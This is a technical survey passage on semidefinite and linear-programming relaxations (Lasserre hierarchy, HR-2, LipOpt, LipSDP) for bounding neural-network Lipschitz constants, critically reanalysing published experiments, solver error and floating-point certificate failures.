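Lasserre's 2001 hierarchy of relaxations adds products of more than two variables. The relaxation of order r uses a moment matrix, whose rows and columns correspond to all products of up to r variables, with repetition allowed. Its entries stand for averages of products of up to 2r variables. For two variables a and b at order 2, the rows and columns correspond to 1, a, b, a², ab and b².

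Each constraint g ≥ 0 also has a localising matrix, which must be positive semidefinite. Each entry stands for the average of g times two of the lower-order products. With this matrix, we can multiply the constraint by squares of polynomials in a proof, not only by constants. For a problem with a quadratic objective and quadratic constraints, the order-1 relaxation is Shor's relaxation.

The extra multipliers fix both failures in the two-neuron example. At order 2 on [−0.5, 0.5], we can multiply constraints by u₁², which equals u₁. The first sign inequality then gives E(u₁x) ≥ E(u₁), while the bound on x gives E(u₁x) ≤ E(u₁)/2. Both can hold only if E(u₁) = 0. The same argument applies to u₂, so the relaxation gives the exact value, 0.

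On [−2, 2], order 3 is enough. At that order, we can multiply the inequality 1 + xd − s ≥ 0 by (u₁u₂)². The product is 0 if either slope is 0, and −1 if both are 1. The relaxation requires the product's average to be nonnegative, so it rules out having both neurons on, and the relaxation's value is 1.

In general, the values decrease towards the true maximum as the order rises, if the region is bounded and the constraints include an explicit bound on the length of the variable vector. Chen and colleagues note that for most problems the sequence reaches the maximum at a finite order. But Magron and Wang note that with n variables, the size of the matrices at order r is proportional to the binomial coefficient C(n + r, r).

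The MNIST problem has 2,068 variables, so its moment matrix has 2,069 rows at order 1 and 2,141,415 at order 2. Storing the larger matrix alone would take about 37 terabytes in double precision.

### Using sparsity

Many large problems are sparse, meaning that each constraint involves only a few of the variables. The sparse version of the hierarchy divides the variables into overlapping groups and gives each group its own, smaller moment matrix. Each constraint and each term of the objective must use variables from a single group. The groups must also satisfy the running intersection property, which means they can be ordered so that the variables each group shares with any earlier groups all lie in a single earlier group. Under these conditions and a bound on each group's variables, the sparse values still converge to the true maximum.

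When the first layer is dense, each neuron's pre-activation depends on all 784 pixels, so its sign constraint involves 785 variables (the pixels and one slope). A second-order matrix for this group of variables has 309,291 rows, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is not practical at this size.

The groups they use for this count leave out the products of t and u in the objective. To include these products, *A Sublevel Moment-SOS Hierarchy for Polynomial Optimization* (Chen, Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) uses one group with all the inputs and slopes, and further groups that each combine the slopes with one entry of t. For the MNIST network, the largest group would have 1,284 variables and a second-order matrix with 826,255 rows.

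### How HR-2 is built

Chen and colleagues call the exact problem "nearly sparse" because, with the pre-activations z as separate variables, every constraint except z = Ax + b involves only one or two variables. Their second-order heuristic relaxation, HR-2, has three parts.

- Each pair {xᵢ, tᵢ} and each pair {uⱼ, zⱼ} has a second-order moment matrix, along with localising matrices for its own constraints.
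- One first-order moment matrix covers all the variables. It contains the products tᵢuⱼ in the objective, which no pair contains.
- The linking constraints z = Ax + b hold only on average. The average of zⱼ − (Ax + b)ⱼ must be 0, and so must the average of its square.

For the MNIST network, each of the 1,284 pairs has a moment matrix with 6 rows and localising matrices with 3 rows. The global matrix has 2,569 rows and about 3.3 million distinct entries. HR-2 is therefore not much larger than Shor's relaxation, which already needs a global matrix. HR-2 produced the upper bound of 12.70 for the trained network in the first section.

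The small blocks recover constraints that Shor's relaxation loses. Within the block for {u, z}, we can multiply (u − 1/2)z ≥ 0 by u² or by (1 − u)². Since u² = u, this gives

E(uz) ≥ 0 and E((u − 1)z) ≥ 0.

These are the two inequalities that describe the whole subdifferential when slopes are continuous, while Shor's relaxation contains only half their sum.

In the two-neuron example, E(u₁z₁) ≥ 0 and E(u₂z₂) ≥ 0 add up to E(s) ≤ E(xd). On [−0.5, 0.5], the third step of the hand proof then becomes E(s²) ≤ E(x²) ≤ 1/4, so the value is at most 0.5. On [−2, 2], p ≥ u replaces p ≥ u − 1/2 in the earlier calculation, which limits u to 4/5 and the value to 1.6. HR-2 attains both values. Adding the same two inequalities for each neuron directly to Shor's relaxation also gives 0.5 and 1.6, without second-order blocks.

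| Method | Value on [−2, 2] | Value on [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| True constant | 1 | 0 |
| Interval relaxation | 2 | 2 |
| Interval relaxation with pre-activation ranges | 2 | 0 |
| LipMIP's linear constraints with fractional slopes | 4/3 | 0 |
| Shor's relaxation | 1.89 | 1.5 |
| HR-2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The two methods that give 0 on the small region both start from pre-activation ranges. HR-2 as published doesn't use these ranges, but they could be added to its blocks. Adding the range −1.5 ≤ z ≤ −0.5 to the blocks for {u₁, z₁} and {u₂, z₂} forces both slopes to 0, because uz can't be nonnegative on average if z is always negative and u is sometimes 1.

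### Why a higher order may not close the gap

The same construction exists for any order d, with larger moment matrices for the pairs. Chen and colleagues sketch an argument that, as d grows, the relaxed solutions approach the averages of a single probability distribution in which z = Ax + b always holds. The two-neuron example shows that this convergence can fail.

For the solution of value 1.6 on [−2, 2], the global matrix contains averages over two equally likely points. One has x = 2 with slopes 1.2 and 0.4, and the other has x = −2 with slopes 0.4 and 1.2. At both points, the slopes sum to 1.6 and t is 1. The block for the first neuron describes a different mixture, in which the slope is 1 and the pre-activation 0 with probability 4/5, and the slope is 0 and the pre-activation −5 with probability 1/5.

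Both mixtures have E(u₁) = E(u₁²) = 0.8, E(z₁) = −1, E(u₁z₁) = 0 and E(z₁²) = 5. These are the only quantities the relaxation compares between the block and the global matrix. Every point of the block's mixture satisfies the exact slope constraints, so no higher-order condition on the block can exclude it. Yet a pre-activation of −5 requires x = −4, which lies outside the region.

The value therefore stays at 1.6 for every order from 2 upwards, although the true constant is 1. Adding the range −3 ≤ z ≤ 1 to each block rules out this mixture but leaves another with value 4/3. The relaxation could reach the exact value only if it placed the slopes and the input in the same higher-order block, as the full hierarchy does.

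### Lifting for deeper networks

With two hidden layers, each term of the objective contains the product of an entry of t, a first-layer slope u and a second-layer slope w. A first-order moment matrix has no entry for E(tuw). Replacing each product uw with a new variable would require too many variables, as described earlier.

Instead, Chen and colleagues add a small matrix for each triple (t, u, w), with rows for 1, t and uw. This matrix is part of the second-order moment matrix for the three variables and contains the missing average. A network with 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons needs 16,000 such matrices, and one with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons needs 7.84 million.

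An alternative uses one larger matrix for each second-layer neuron, with rows for 1, each entry of t, and the product of that neuron's slope with each first-layer slope. The last network would then need only 100 matrices with 885 rows each, but together they would contain 8.84 million new averages.

For two hidden layers, both HR-1 and HR-2 include these cubic terms. HR-1 imposes all the other constraints only on average, as Shor's relaxation does, while HR-2 adds second-order blocks for the pairs. The last diagonal entry of each small matrix stands for E(u²w²), and the printed programs omit the upper bound it needs. E(tuw) can then grow without limit, so the maximum is infinite. Since the slopes are 0 or 1, an implementation can fix this by setting the entry equal to E(uw), which appears in the global matrix and is at most 1.

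### Relaxations between first and second order

HR-2 adds second-order blocks for pairs of variables. The sublevel hierarchy of Chen, Lasserre and colleagues generalises this to blocks of any size. The user chooses the number of variables in each block, called the level, and the number of blocks for each constraint, called the depth. Level 0 is Shor's relaxation, and HR-2 uses blocks of two variables. If the blocks cover all the variables, they give the full second-order relaxation. At level 8, a block's moment matrix has 45 rows.

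The experiments tested the hierarchy on random networks with one hidden layer and as many hidden neurons as inputs. The regions were ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.1 and radius 10, with the larger ball standing in for the whole input space.

| Neurons | Radius | Shor's relaxation | Level 8 | Solution or best lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.88 | 2.75 | 2.68 |
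| 40 | 10 | 9.07 | 8.78 | 7.40 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.581 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2.23 | 2.19 | 1.73 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 7.30 | 7.07 | 5.02 |

The larger blocks help most on small networks and large regions. For 10 neurons and radius 10, they close the whole gap between Shor's relaxation and the reference value. For 40 neurons, they close 17% of the gap at radius 10, where the solver's time rises from 33 to 334 seconds, and 10% at radius 0.1, where the time rises from 144 to 254 seconds.

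The paper concludes that local constants are harder to estimate than global ones. The two-neuron example supports this: the error of Shor's relaxation is 0.89 on the large interval and 1.5 on the small one. But the last column of the table mixes exact solutions with lower bounds without marking which is which, so the 41% overestimate for 40 neurons at radius 0.1 is an upper limit on the true error. Exact solvers have handled trained networks with 60 neurons, so they could probably determine the true error for networks of this size.

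Nobody knows in general which variables to put in the blocks. For the Lipschitz problem, the experiments used neighbouring variables in their given order. On max-cut, a standard problem about dividing a graph into two parts, the paper compared eight selection rules in eight settings. Random selection gave the best bound in four settings, more than any other rule.

### Low-rank solvers with a check for global optimality

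The global matrix accounts for most of the time and memory that all these relaxations need. Standard solvers use interior-point methods, whose time per iteration grows with the cube of the matrix size. Burer–Monteiro factorisation avoids storing the matrix M by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has only a few columns. Any matrix of this form is automatically positive semidefinite. If Y has two columns, the 2,069-row matrix for the MNIST network can be represented with 4,138 numbers instead of about 2.1 million.

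The new problem is nonconvex, so a solver may stop at a local optimum whose value is too low. The solver checks for this by combining the multipliers for the constraints into a certificate matrix. If this matrix is positive semidefinite, the multipliers supply a proof like the one above, and the local optimum is the global optimum of the relaxation. Otherwise, the solver can add a column to Y and continue.

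Chiu and Zhang applied this approach to neural networks in 2023, using the standard semidefinite relaxation for bounding a network's outputs. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues extend it to a tighter relaxation in *(DNN)²* (2026). They split each pre-activation into its positive and negative parts, which are both nonnegative and have product 0. Products of nonnegative variables are nonnegative, so they also require every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative, a condition known as double nonnegativity. They cite earlier experiments by Brown and colleagues in which omitting this condition led to relative errors between 10² and 10⁴.

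The additional constraints complicate the check because the multipliers are no longer unique. The solver can return multipliers that fail to prove optimality even when the solution is optimal. Zhang and colleagues therefore search among all valid multipliers for a set whose certificate matrix has no negative eigenvalue. In tests on 100 ReLU networks, their bounds equalled the exact value in 95% of cases, and running time grew roughly linearly with network size.

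Both low-rank methods address the outputs of a network, not its Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz problem for one hidden layer has the same quadratic form, and its complementarity constraints for the slopes are also products of nonnegative quantities that must equal 0. One could therefore try the same approach on it, although the results for outputs don't show how tight the Lipschitz bounds would be.

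### What solver error does to a bound

The hand proof uses exact fractions, but an SDP solver uses rounded numbers and stops when the constraints hold to within a tolerance, so its output is not quite a proof. The value of a nearly optimal moment matrix is also the wrong number to report, because it approaches the relaxation's maximum from below, while the value of the dual problem, which the solver uses to search for the proof, approaches it from above.

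The error in a dual solution can be bounded after solving. Suppose that, once any negative multipliers are set to 0, the solution gives a lower bound of vᵀSv on B minus the objective at every permitted point, where v contains 1 and all the variables. If S has no negative eigenvalue, B is a valid bound. If its smallest eigenvalue is −δ, the objective can exceed B by at most δ‖v‖². For Shor's relaxation of the MNIST network with inputs between −1 and 1, ‖v‖² is at most 2,069, so δ = 10⁻⁶ adds about 0.002 to the bound. With the same δ, the correction is about 0.08 over a ball of radius 10 around the origin. The smallest eigenvalue also needs a rigorous lower bound.

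Chen and colleagues report their solver's values without a correction of this kind. These values are probably still upper bounds, because the relaxation usually overestimates the true constant by far more than the solver's error, but this does not prove that they are. When the relaxation is exact, the solver's error could put the reported value below the true constant.

Numerical errors have produced false certificates in practice. *GloRo*, a method for training robust networks, certifies inputs using bounds on the layers' norms. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of certified networks, describes how Tobler and colleagues exploited flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on an even larger share of the images.

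### Networks that run in floating point

Even an exact Lipschitz constant describes the network in real arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds every operation. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this difference can invalidate a certificate. Rounding can change an output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the deployed network has no finite Lipschitz constant that could replace L in the margin test.

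Murray tested a certifier that computes in exact fractions and had been formally verified by Tobler and colleagues. For three ordinary image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, he found pairs of inputs that refute its certificates, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii people use in practice, he found no false certificate for any test image.

An attacker who controls the weights can make the problem much worse. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In real arithmetic this leaves the outputs almost unchanged, but in floating point the large numbers make rounding errors about a million times bigger. Test accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at an ℓ₂ radius of 0.3, and Murray found a misclassified image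 within that radius for 24 of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the same attack produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total.

His remedy keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the real-arithmetic network and adds a separate bound on the rounding error over the whole ball. The margin must then exceed εL plus an allowance for rounding. This removes few certificates on most of the networks he tested, but CIFAR-10 is an exception. Because the allowance is separate from L, the same test could use a bound from a semidefinite relaxation, provided that the bound includes the solver's error and the rounding analysis covers the same region.

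## Experiments comparing exact and interval slope constraints

Chen and colleagues introduced and tested the exact slope constraints in a 2020 paper. They bounded ℓ∞ Lipschitz constants with their own semidefinite relaxations, which use the exact constraints, and with LipOpt, which uses the interval relaxation. They ran everything on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so the running times and memory failures below reflect modest hardware for 2020.

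### How LipOpt computes a bound

Like the semidefinite relaxations of the previous section, LipOpt searches for a proof that λ is an upper bound on the objective p. Latorre and colleagues first rescale every variable to lie between 0 and 1. They then write λ − p as a sum, with nonnegative weights, of products of factors v and 1 − v, where v can be any of the variables. If the products have degree at most k, finding the smallest λ for which this is possible is a linear program, and its value is the bound LipOpt-k.

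For the two-neuron function of the earlier sections, p is t(u₁ + u₂). With t = 2s − 1, the proof is

2 − (2s − 1)(u₁ + u₂) = (1 − u₁) + 2u₁(1 − s) + (1 − u₂) + 2u₂(1 − s).

No term on the right can be negative, so 2 is a valid bound, and LipOpt-2 returns it. The true constant on [−2, 2] is 1, but a higher degree can't improve the bound because 2 is the maximum of the interval relaxation. On larger networks, a low degree usually overestimates the interval maximum. Raising the degree brings the bound down towards that maximum, but the linear program grows very quickly.

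### Random networks with one hidden layer

The main tests use random networks with 80 inputs and 80 hidden neurons. Chen and colleagues used Latorre and colleagues' code to generate ten networks for each sparsity level s. Each neuron connects only to inputs whose index is close to its own, and a larger s widens this range. Under the rule in the paper's printed example, about a quarter of the weights are still zero at s = 80, the densest setting.

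For "global" constants, the region is a ball of radius 10 around the origin, which the paper uses for numerical reasons. The table gives the bounds for a single network at each of four levels, with solver times in brackets. The last column gives the lower bound from 50,000 sampled gradients.

| s | HR-2 | LipOpt-3 | LipOpt-4 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.45 (3 s) | 1.55 (2 s) | 1.43 (128 s) | 1.05 |
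| 40 | 2.05 (8 s) | 2.86 (10 s) | Out of memory | 1.56 |
| 60 | 2.41 (9 s) | 3.85 (21 s) | Out of memory | 1.65 |
| 80 | 2.68 (10 s) | 4.68 (71 s) | Out of memory | 1.86 |

At s = 80, HR-2 gives a bound 43% below LipOpt-3's in about a seventh of the time. HR-2's bound is still 44% above the sampled value, but sampling covers few of the possible activation patterns, so the true error may be much smaller.

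On the sparsest networks (s = 10 and s = 20), LipOpt-3 gave slightly tighter bounds than HR-2 over the ten networks at each level. However, HR-2 was tighter than LipOpt-3 on the single s = 20 network in the table. LipOpt-4 was tighter than HR-2 on that network, but took about 40 times as much solver time.

The times cover only the solver, not model building. This does not obviously favour either method, but LipOpt-4 failed while building the model, before its solver started. Its "out of memory" result therefore applies to this code on this laptop and not to the method in general.

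The experiments on local constants use a radius of 0.1, and the paper presents their results only as plots. LipOpt-3 again did well on sparse networks and fell behind on denser ones. HR-2 was strictly tighter than Shor's relaxation when s exceeded 40, but took about five times as long. In the global tests, the two methods gave nearly the same values.

LipOpt's local performance depends on whether the user first narrows the slope intervals with pre-activation ranges. Chen and colleagues do not state whether they did this. The vertical axes of their local plots end lower than those of their global plots, which suggests that they did. Without narrowing, the slopes would range over all of [0, 1], and the bound would not depend on the radius.

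### Two hidden layers

The second family has 40 inputs and hidden layers of 40 and 10 neurons. Here the table in the paper's main text uses HR-1, the first-order relaxation. (The values are finite, so the code must have included the upper bound that is missing from the printed programs.)

| s | HR-1 | LipOpt-3 | LipOpt-4 | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 (271 s) | 0.56 (4 s) | 0.29 (322 s) | 0.20 |
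| 40 | 1.16 (166 s) | 1.68 (5 s) | 0.85 (7.8 hours) | 0.48 |
| 60 | 1.82 (175 s) | 3.01 (8 s) | Out of memory | 0.61 |
| 80 | 2.05 (174 s) | 3.57 (6 s) | Out of memory | 0.62 |

HR-1 gives tighter bounds than LipOpt-3 at every level but takes 20 to 70 times as long. Both bounds are far above the sampled values on the denser networks. At s = 80, the HR-1 bound is 3.3 times the largest sampled gradient, and the LipOpt-3 bound is 5.8 times the largest sampled gradient.

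LipOpt-4 gives an upper bound on the maximum of the interval relaxation, so at s = 20 that maximum is at most 0.29. HR-1 starts from the exact constraints but still returns 0.50. On this network, relaxing the exact problem with HR-1 therefore adds more error than the exact constraints could have removed from the interval model. The same holds at s = 40, where the interval maximum is at most 0.85 and HR-1 returns 1.16.

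The appendix repeats these tests for smaller and larger networks. HR-2 was worse than LipOpt-3 with 10 inputs and two hidden layers of 10 neurons, but better with at least 20 inputs and s above 10. In the local tests, HR-2 was strictly tighter than HR-1 only for s above 40, and it took about three times as long.

### The trained MNIST network

The trained network has 784 inputs and one hidden layer of 500 neurons. It comes from 2018 work by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang on training networks with certificates. Chen and colleagues bounded one of the network's ten scores.

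| Method | Bound, radius 0.1 | Time | Bound, radius 10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HR-2 | 12.70 | 5.7 hours | 14.56 | 3.4 hours |
| Shor's relaxation | 16.07 | 70 minutes | 17.85 | 48 minutes |
| LipOpt-3 | Out of memory | – | Out of memory | – |
| Sampling | 8.20 | – | 9.69 | – |

On the small ball, HR-2's bound is 1.55 times the sampled value, and the bound from Shor's relaxation is 1.96 times that value. HR-2's bound is therefore 21% lower, but HR-2 takes 4.9 times as long to run. On the large ball, the ratios are 1.50 for HR-2 and 1.84 for Shor's relaxation.

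Shrinking the radius from 10 to 0.1 lowers the HR-2 bound by only 13% and the sampled value by 15%. For this network and score, the Lipschitz constant on the small ball does not appear to be much smaller than on the large one.

LipOpt-3 failed because the problem was too large. Even with the savings that Latorre and colleagues get from a network's structure, a dense network of this size has about 1.9 billion admissible products of degree at most 3, and storing one double-precision number for each would take 15 GB. The largest network they tested had two hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, but they had pruned 95% of its weights. Without a LipOpt-3 result, the experiment on the trained network compares only two relaxations of the exact problem, not exact and interval constraints.

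### Certification tests

Chen and colleagues also counted how many inputs the bounds certify. They drew 20,000 random points in 80 dimensions, half near a sphere of radius 1 and half near a sphere of radius 2, and trained an 80–80 network to tell the two groups apart. They then computed a single Lipschitz bound L over the box where every coordinate lies between −3 and 3, and used it for all one million random test points, whose coordinates lay between −2.9 and 2.9. A point is certified at radius ε if the absolute value of its score exceeds εL.

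For MNIST they computed an HR-2 bound for the difference between the two scores in each of the 45 pairs of digits, over the radius-2 ball described in the first section. These bounds range from 7.36 to 10.23, with a mean of 8.27. All are below the 12.70 for a single score, because whatever the two scores have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

| Radius ε | Two-class network, HR-2 | Two-class network, LipOpt-3 | MNIST, HR-2 |
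|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.51% | 69.03% | 98.80% |
| 0.02 | 75.02% | 37.84% | 97.24% |
| 0.03 | 62.46% | 4.78% | 95.16% |
| 0.04 | 49.89% | 0.15% | 92.84% |
| 0.05 | 37.22% | 0% | 90.18% |
| 0.06 | 24.36% | 0% | 87.10% |
| 0.07 | 8.15% | 0% | 83.01% |
| 0.08 | 2.75% | 0% | 78.34% |
| 0.09 | 0.76% | 0% | 73.54% |
| 0.10 | 0.12% | 0% | 67.63% |

HR-2's ten wins over LipOpt-3 in the two-class columns all reflect a single difference in their Lipschitz constants. Each method uses one L for all points, so the certified share depends only on the product εL. LipOpt-3 certifies 37.84% of the points at ε = 0.02, and HR-2 certifies 37.22% at ε = 0.05. LipOpt-3 certifies 0.15% at ε = 0.04, and HR-2 certifies 0.12% at ε = 0.10. Both pairs imply that LipOpt-3's constant is about 2.5 times HR-2's, and the rest of the table follows from that ratio and the distribution of the scores.

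The test points are also unlike the training data. If they are uniform over the box, their typical distance from the origin is about 15, while the training points lie at distances of about 1 and 2. The shares are therefore weak evidence of how many realistic inputs the method would certify.

None of these tests measures the benefit of computing a separate bound around each input. They use one constant for a large region to save computing time, but that constant has to cover the steepest part of the region, wherever it is. At 3.4 to 5.7 hours per run, the 45 MNIST bounds would take between 6 and 11 days. Separate bounds for 10,000 images and nine rival digits per image would take almost 60 years at the slower rate.

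Chen and colleagues compare their 67.63% at radius 0.1 with 65% for Grad-cert, an earlier certificate by Raghunathan and colleagues, and attribute the improvement to the exact formulation of the slopes. According to Latorre and colleagues, the earlier bound is Shor's relaxation of the interval problem. The comparison is therefore the closest that Chen and colleagues come to a fair test of the constraints, since both bounds come from semidefinite programs.

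The gain is small. Judging by how fast the certified share falls near radius 0.1, constants about 4% larger would reduce 67.63% to 65%. Even this gain may not come from the exact constraints, because HR-2 also has second-order blocks and covers only a ball of radius 2. The two percentages may also be defined differently. Chen and colleagues count an image if its predicted label can't change, even if that label is wrong. If the 65% includes only correctly classified images, this difference explains part of the gap.

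The choice of network may have kept the gap small. Raghunathan and colleagues used their bound as a training penalty, and the network's name, SDP-NN, suggests they trained it this way. Such a network would be unusually easy for the interval method.

### Constraints or relaxation?

HR-2 and LipOpt differ in two ways at once.

| | Linear program | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|
| Interval slopes | LipOpt-3, LipOpt-4 | Not run |
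| Exact slopes | Not run | Shor's relaxation, HR-1, HR-2 |

Isolating the effect of the constraints would require comparing two methods in the same column. Chen and colleagues point out that their version of Shor's relaxation differs from Latorre and colleagues' because it starts from a different problem, but they did not run the other version. The appendices don't include this comparison either. Two of them apply the same methods to more random networks, and the third lists the 45 MNIST constants.

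We can work out part of the answer for the global tests on 80–80 networks without new experiments. As an earlier section showed, the interval relaxation is exact over the whole input space when the weight vectors are linearly independent. For such a network, it is also exact over any ball whose interior contains an input x* where every pre-activation is zero, because tiny steps away from x* can produce any combination of pre-activation signs.

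The semidefinite bounds are equal too. Any solution of Shor's relaxation of the interval problem can again be viewed as a random vector, with slopes u and direction t. We can extend it with the input near x* whose pre-activations are z = δ(u − 1/2), with δ small and positive. Each sign product (u − 1/2)z then equals δ(u − 1/2)², which is never negative, so the exact sign constraints hold. The objective is unchanged, so adding these constraints can't lower the bound.

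HR-2's second-order blocks don't change this. The block for a pair {u, z} can use a mixture of two permitted points, (u, z) = (1, δ/2) and (u, z) = (0, −δ/2). This mixture has the same averages as the global matrix. A similar mixture works for each pair {x, t}.

In an 80–80 network, x* solves 80 linear equations in 80 unknowns, so it exists with probability one if the weights are random. If the network is dense and all weights and biases are independent normal variables with the same variance, x* lies in the ball of radius 10 about 79% of the time. Smaller biases make this more likely, and without biases x* is the origin.

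When x* lies in the ball, the exact constraints do not tighten a network's global bound, so the whole difference between HR-2 and LipOpt-3 comes from using a semidefinite program instead of a linear one. This probably applies to many of the global results, possibly including the gap between 2.68 and 4.68.

The argument also accounts for the nearly equal results of HR-2 and Shor's relaxation in the global tests. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the networks, but the two methods differ on the same networks in the local tests, where the ball has radius 0.1 and will rarely contain x*. On the trained network they differ even at radius 10. Unless this difference comes from solver error, the network's weight vectors are dependent or no input inside the ball switches all 500 neurons at once.

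Because the region is restricted to a ball, HR-2's "global" values are valid only inside that ball, whereas LipOpt's bounds with slopes in [0, 1] hold everywhere. For example, the function ReLU(x − 11) has Lipschitz constant 0 on the ball of radius 10 but 1 on the whole line. For a fair global comparison, both methods would have to bound the constant over the same region.

### Evidence from the interval side

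Latorre and colleagues compared LipOpt with the semidefinite program that uses interval slopes. On their random networks, LipOpt's bounds were already competitive at the lowest possible degree. At one degree higher (LipOpt-3 for one hidden layer), its bounds were tighter than the semidefinite program's in every configuration they tested.

Chen and colleagues' later semidefinite bounds reversed this ranking, beating LipOpt-3 on dense networks. The reversal is more likely due to a difference in network density than to the exact constraints, because LipOpt loses accuracy as networks become denser. Latorre and colleagues define their networks without biases. For such networks with one hidden layer and independent weight vectors, the argument above shows that the exact constraints would leave the semidefinite bound unchanged over any ball around the origin.

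Their pruned MNIST network shows how little room there can be for improvement. For the score of the digit 8, they obtained the following global values:

| Method | Value |
|---|---|
| Sampling (lower bound) | 84.2 |
| LipOpt-4 | 88.3 |
| LipOpt-3 | 94.6 |
| Semidefinite program with interval slopes | 98.8 |
| Product of the layers' norms | 691.5 |

The true constant is at least 84.2, so even exact slope constraints could lower the LipOpt-4 bound of 88.3 by at most 4.6%. A better relaxation of the interval problem had already lowered the bound from 98.8 to 88.3. These figures are for the global constant of one sparse network, and exact constraints can help more on small regions. The interval model can also use part of the same information there. In tests on 15 random networks, narrowing the slope intervals gave LipOpt-3 local bounds clearly below its global ones.

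Later publications from the same group do not settle the question. Chen and colleagues' 2021 paper on the sublevel hierarchy uses the exact constraints in every Lipschitz test, so it compares relaxations rather than slope constraints. Magron and Wang reprint the 2020 tables without new runs, leave out the two-class test, and repeat the claim that the exact formulation explains the improvement from 65% to 67%.

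A small experiment is still missing. It would apply Shor's relaxation to the exact and interval problems on the same networks, over balls of radius 0.1, using the narrowed slope ranges for the interval problem. On small networks, LipMIP could compute the true local Lipschitz constant. The results would separate the error due to the slope constraints from the error due to the relaxation.

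## Bounds in the Euclidean norm from quadratic constraints

The semidefinite programs described so far bound the size of a gradient, mostly for ℓ∞ perturbations. Another family compares the network's outputs at two inputs without computing a gradient. It suits the Euclidean norm because the squared length of a vector is quadratic. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) introduced LipSDP, the best-known member of this family.

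### From two inputs to a matrix inequality

Feed two inputs to a network and look at one neuron. Let Δz be the difference between its two pre-activations and Δy the difference between its two outputs. If the neuron is on at both inputs, Δy = Δz. If it is off at both, Δy = 0. If it switches, Δy lies in between: from z = −1 to z = 2, Δz is 3 and Δy is 2. A ReLU's output change is therefore always between 0 and 1 times its input change, which is the same as

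Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0.

Fazlyab and colleagues call this property slope restriction.

Now take one hidden layer with weights A and output weights C. The biases cancel when we subtract one input from the other, so Δz = AΔx, and the output changes by CΔy. LipSDP searches for a number ρ and a nonnegative multiplier λᵢ for each neuron such that

‖CΔy‖² − ρ‖Δx‖² + 2Σλᵢ Δyᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δyᵢ) ≤ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δy. In a real network the sum can't be negative, so ‖CΔy‖² is at most ρ‖Δx‖² and √ρ is a valid Lipschitz bound. If T is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the condition says that the matrix

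[ −ρI, AᵀT ; TA, CᵀC − 2T ]

has no positive eigenvalue (the semicolon separates the two rows of blocks). The matrix is linear in ρ and T, so minimising ρ is a semidefinite program.

For the two-neuron function f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(−x − 1), the best choice is λ₁ = λ₂ = 2 and ρ = 4. The left-hand side is then

−(Δy₁ − Δy₂ − 2Δx)² − 2(Δy₁ + Δy₂)²,

which is never positive. LipSDP returns √4 = 2, although the true constant is 1.

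LipSDP is never worse than the product of the layers' norms, because T = ‖C‖²I satisfies the condition with ρ = ‖A‖²‖C‖². *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) uses half this T to argue that a suitable ρ always exists. That conclusion is right, but with half this T no ρ works for the two-neuron function. LipSDP gives a smaller bound than the product when signs cancel between layers. For example, if both output weights of the two-neuron function are 1, LipSDP returns the correct constant, 1, while the product is still 2.

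For deeper networks, Fazlyab and colleagues stack the changes in all the neurons into one vector and build one large matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes this method, LipSDP, as the least conservative one with a polynomial-time guarantee, but says it has severe problems at practical depths and widths. Layer-by-layer versions, which the next section covers, require less computation.

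### Why LipSDP cannot beat the interval relaxation

The inequality Δy(Δz − Δy) ≥ 0 holds exactly when Δy = uΔz for some u between 0 and 1. LipSDP's condition must therefore hold at Δy = diag(u)AΔx for every vector u of slopes in [0, 1], including combinations of slopes that no input produces. So √ρ is at least the largest norm of C diag(u)A over all such u, which is the maximum of the interval relaxation.

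The multipliers are also not specific to ReLU. Tanh has slopes between 0 and 1 too, so the same ρ certifies a tanh network with the same weights.

### The coupled version is not a valid bound

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed versions of LipSDP with different numbers of multipliers, from one per layer to one for every pair of neurons. The version with pairs was meant to be the most accurate. It adds, for neurons i and j, the constraint

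(Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)[(Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δyᵢ − Δyⱼ)] ≥ 0.

The reasoning was that all neurons apply the same function, so slope restriction should also hold between neurons. It does hold between the values of two neurons at a single input, since these are two points on the same graph. But the constraint above compares changes, which involve four points, and slope restriction applies only to pairs of points.

Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample. Let one ReLU's pre-activation go from −1.5 to 0 and another's from 0 to 1. The pre-activations change by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The left-hand side is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (In the paper's matrix form, which doubles this, the value should be −3, not the printed −2.)

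Because the constraint is false, the program can certify bounds below the true Lipschitz constant. For example, the function ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) has slope 1 between −1 and 1. Both neurons have input weight 1, so Δz₁ = Δz₂ and the constraint reduces to −(Δy₁ − Δy₂)² ≥ 0. This forces the two neurons' outputs to change equally, so the program certifies a Lipschitz constant of 0. Pauli and colleagues show the same failure on a two-neuron tanh network that approximates a cosine. The network's slope reaches about 0.93 in absolute value, but the coupled program accepts arbitrarily small bounds.

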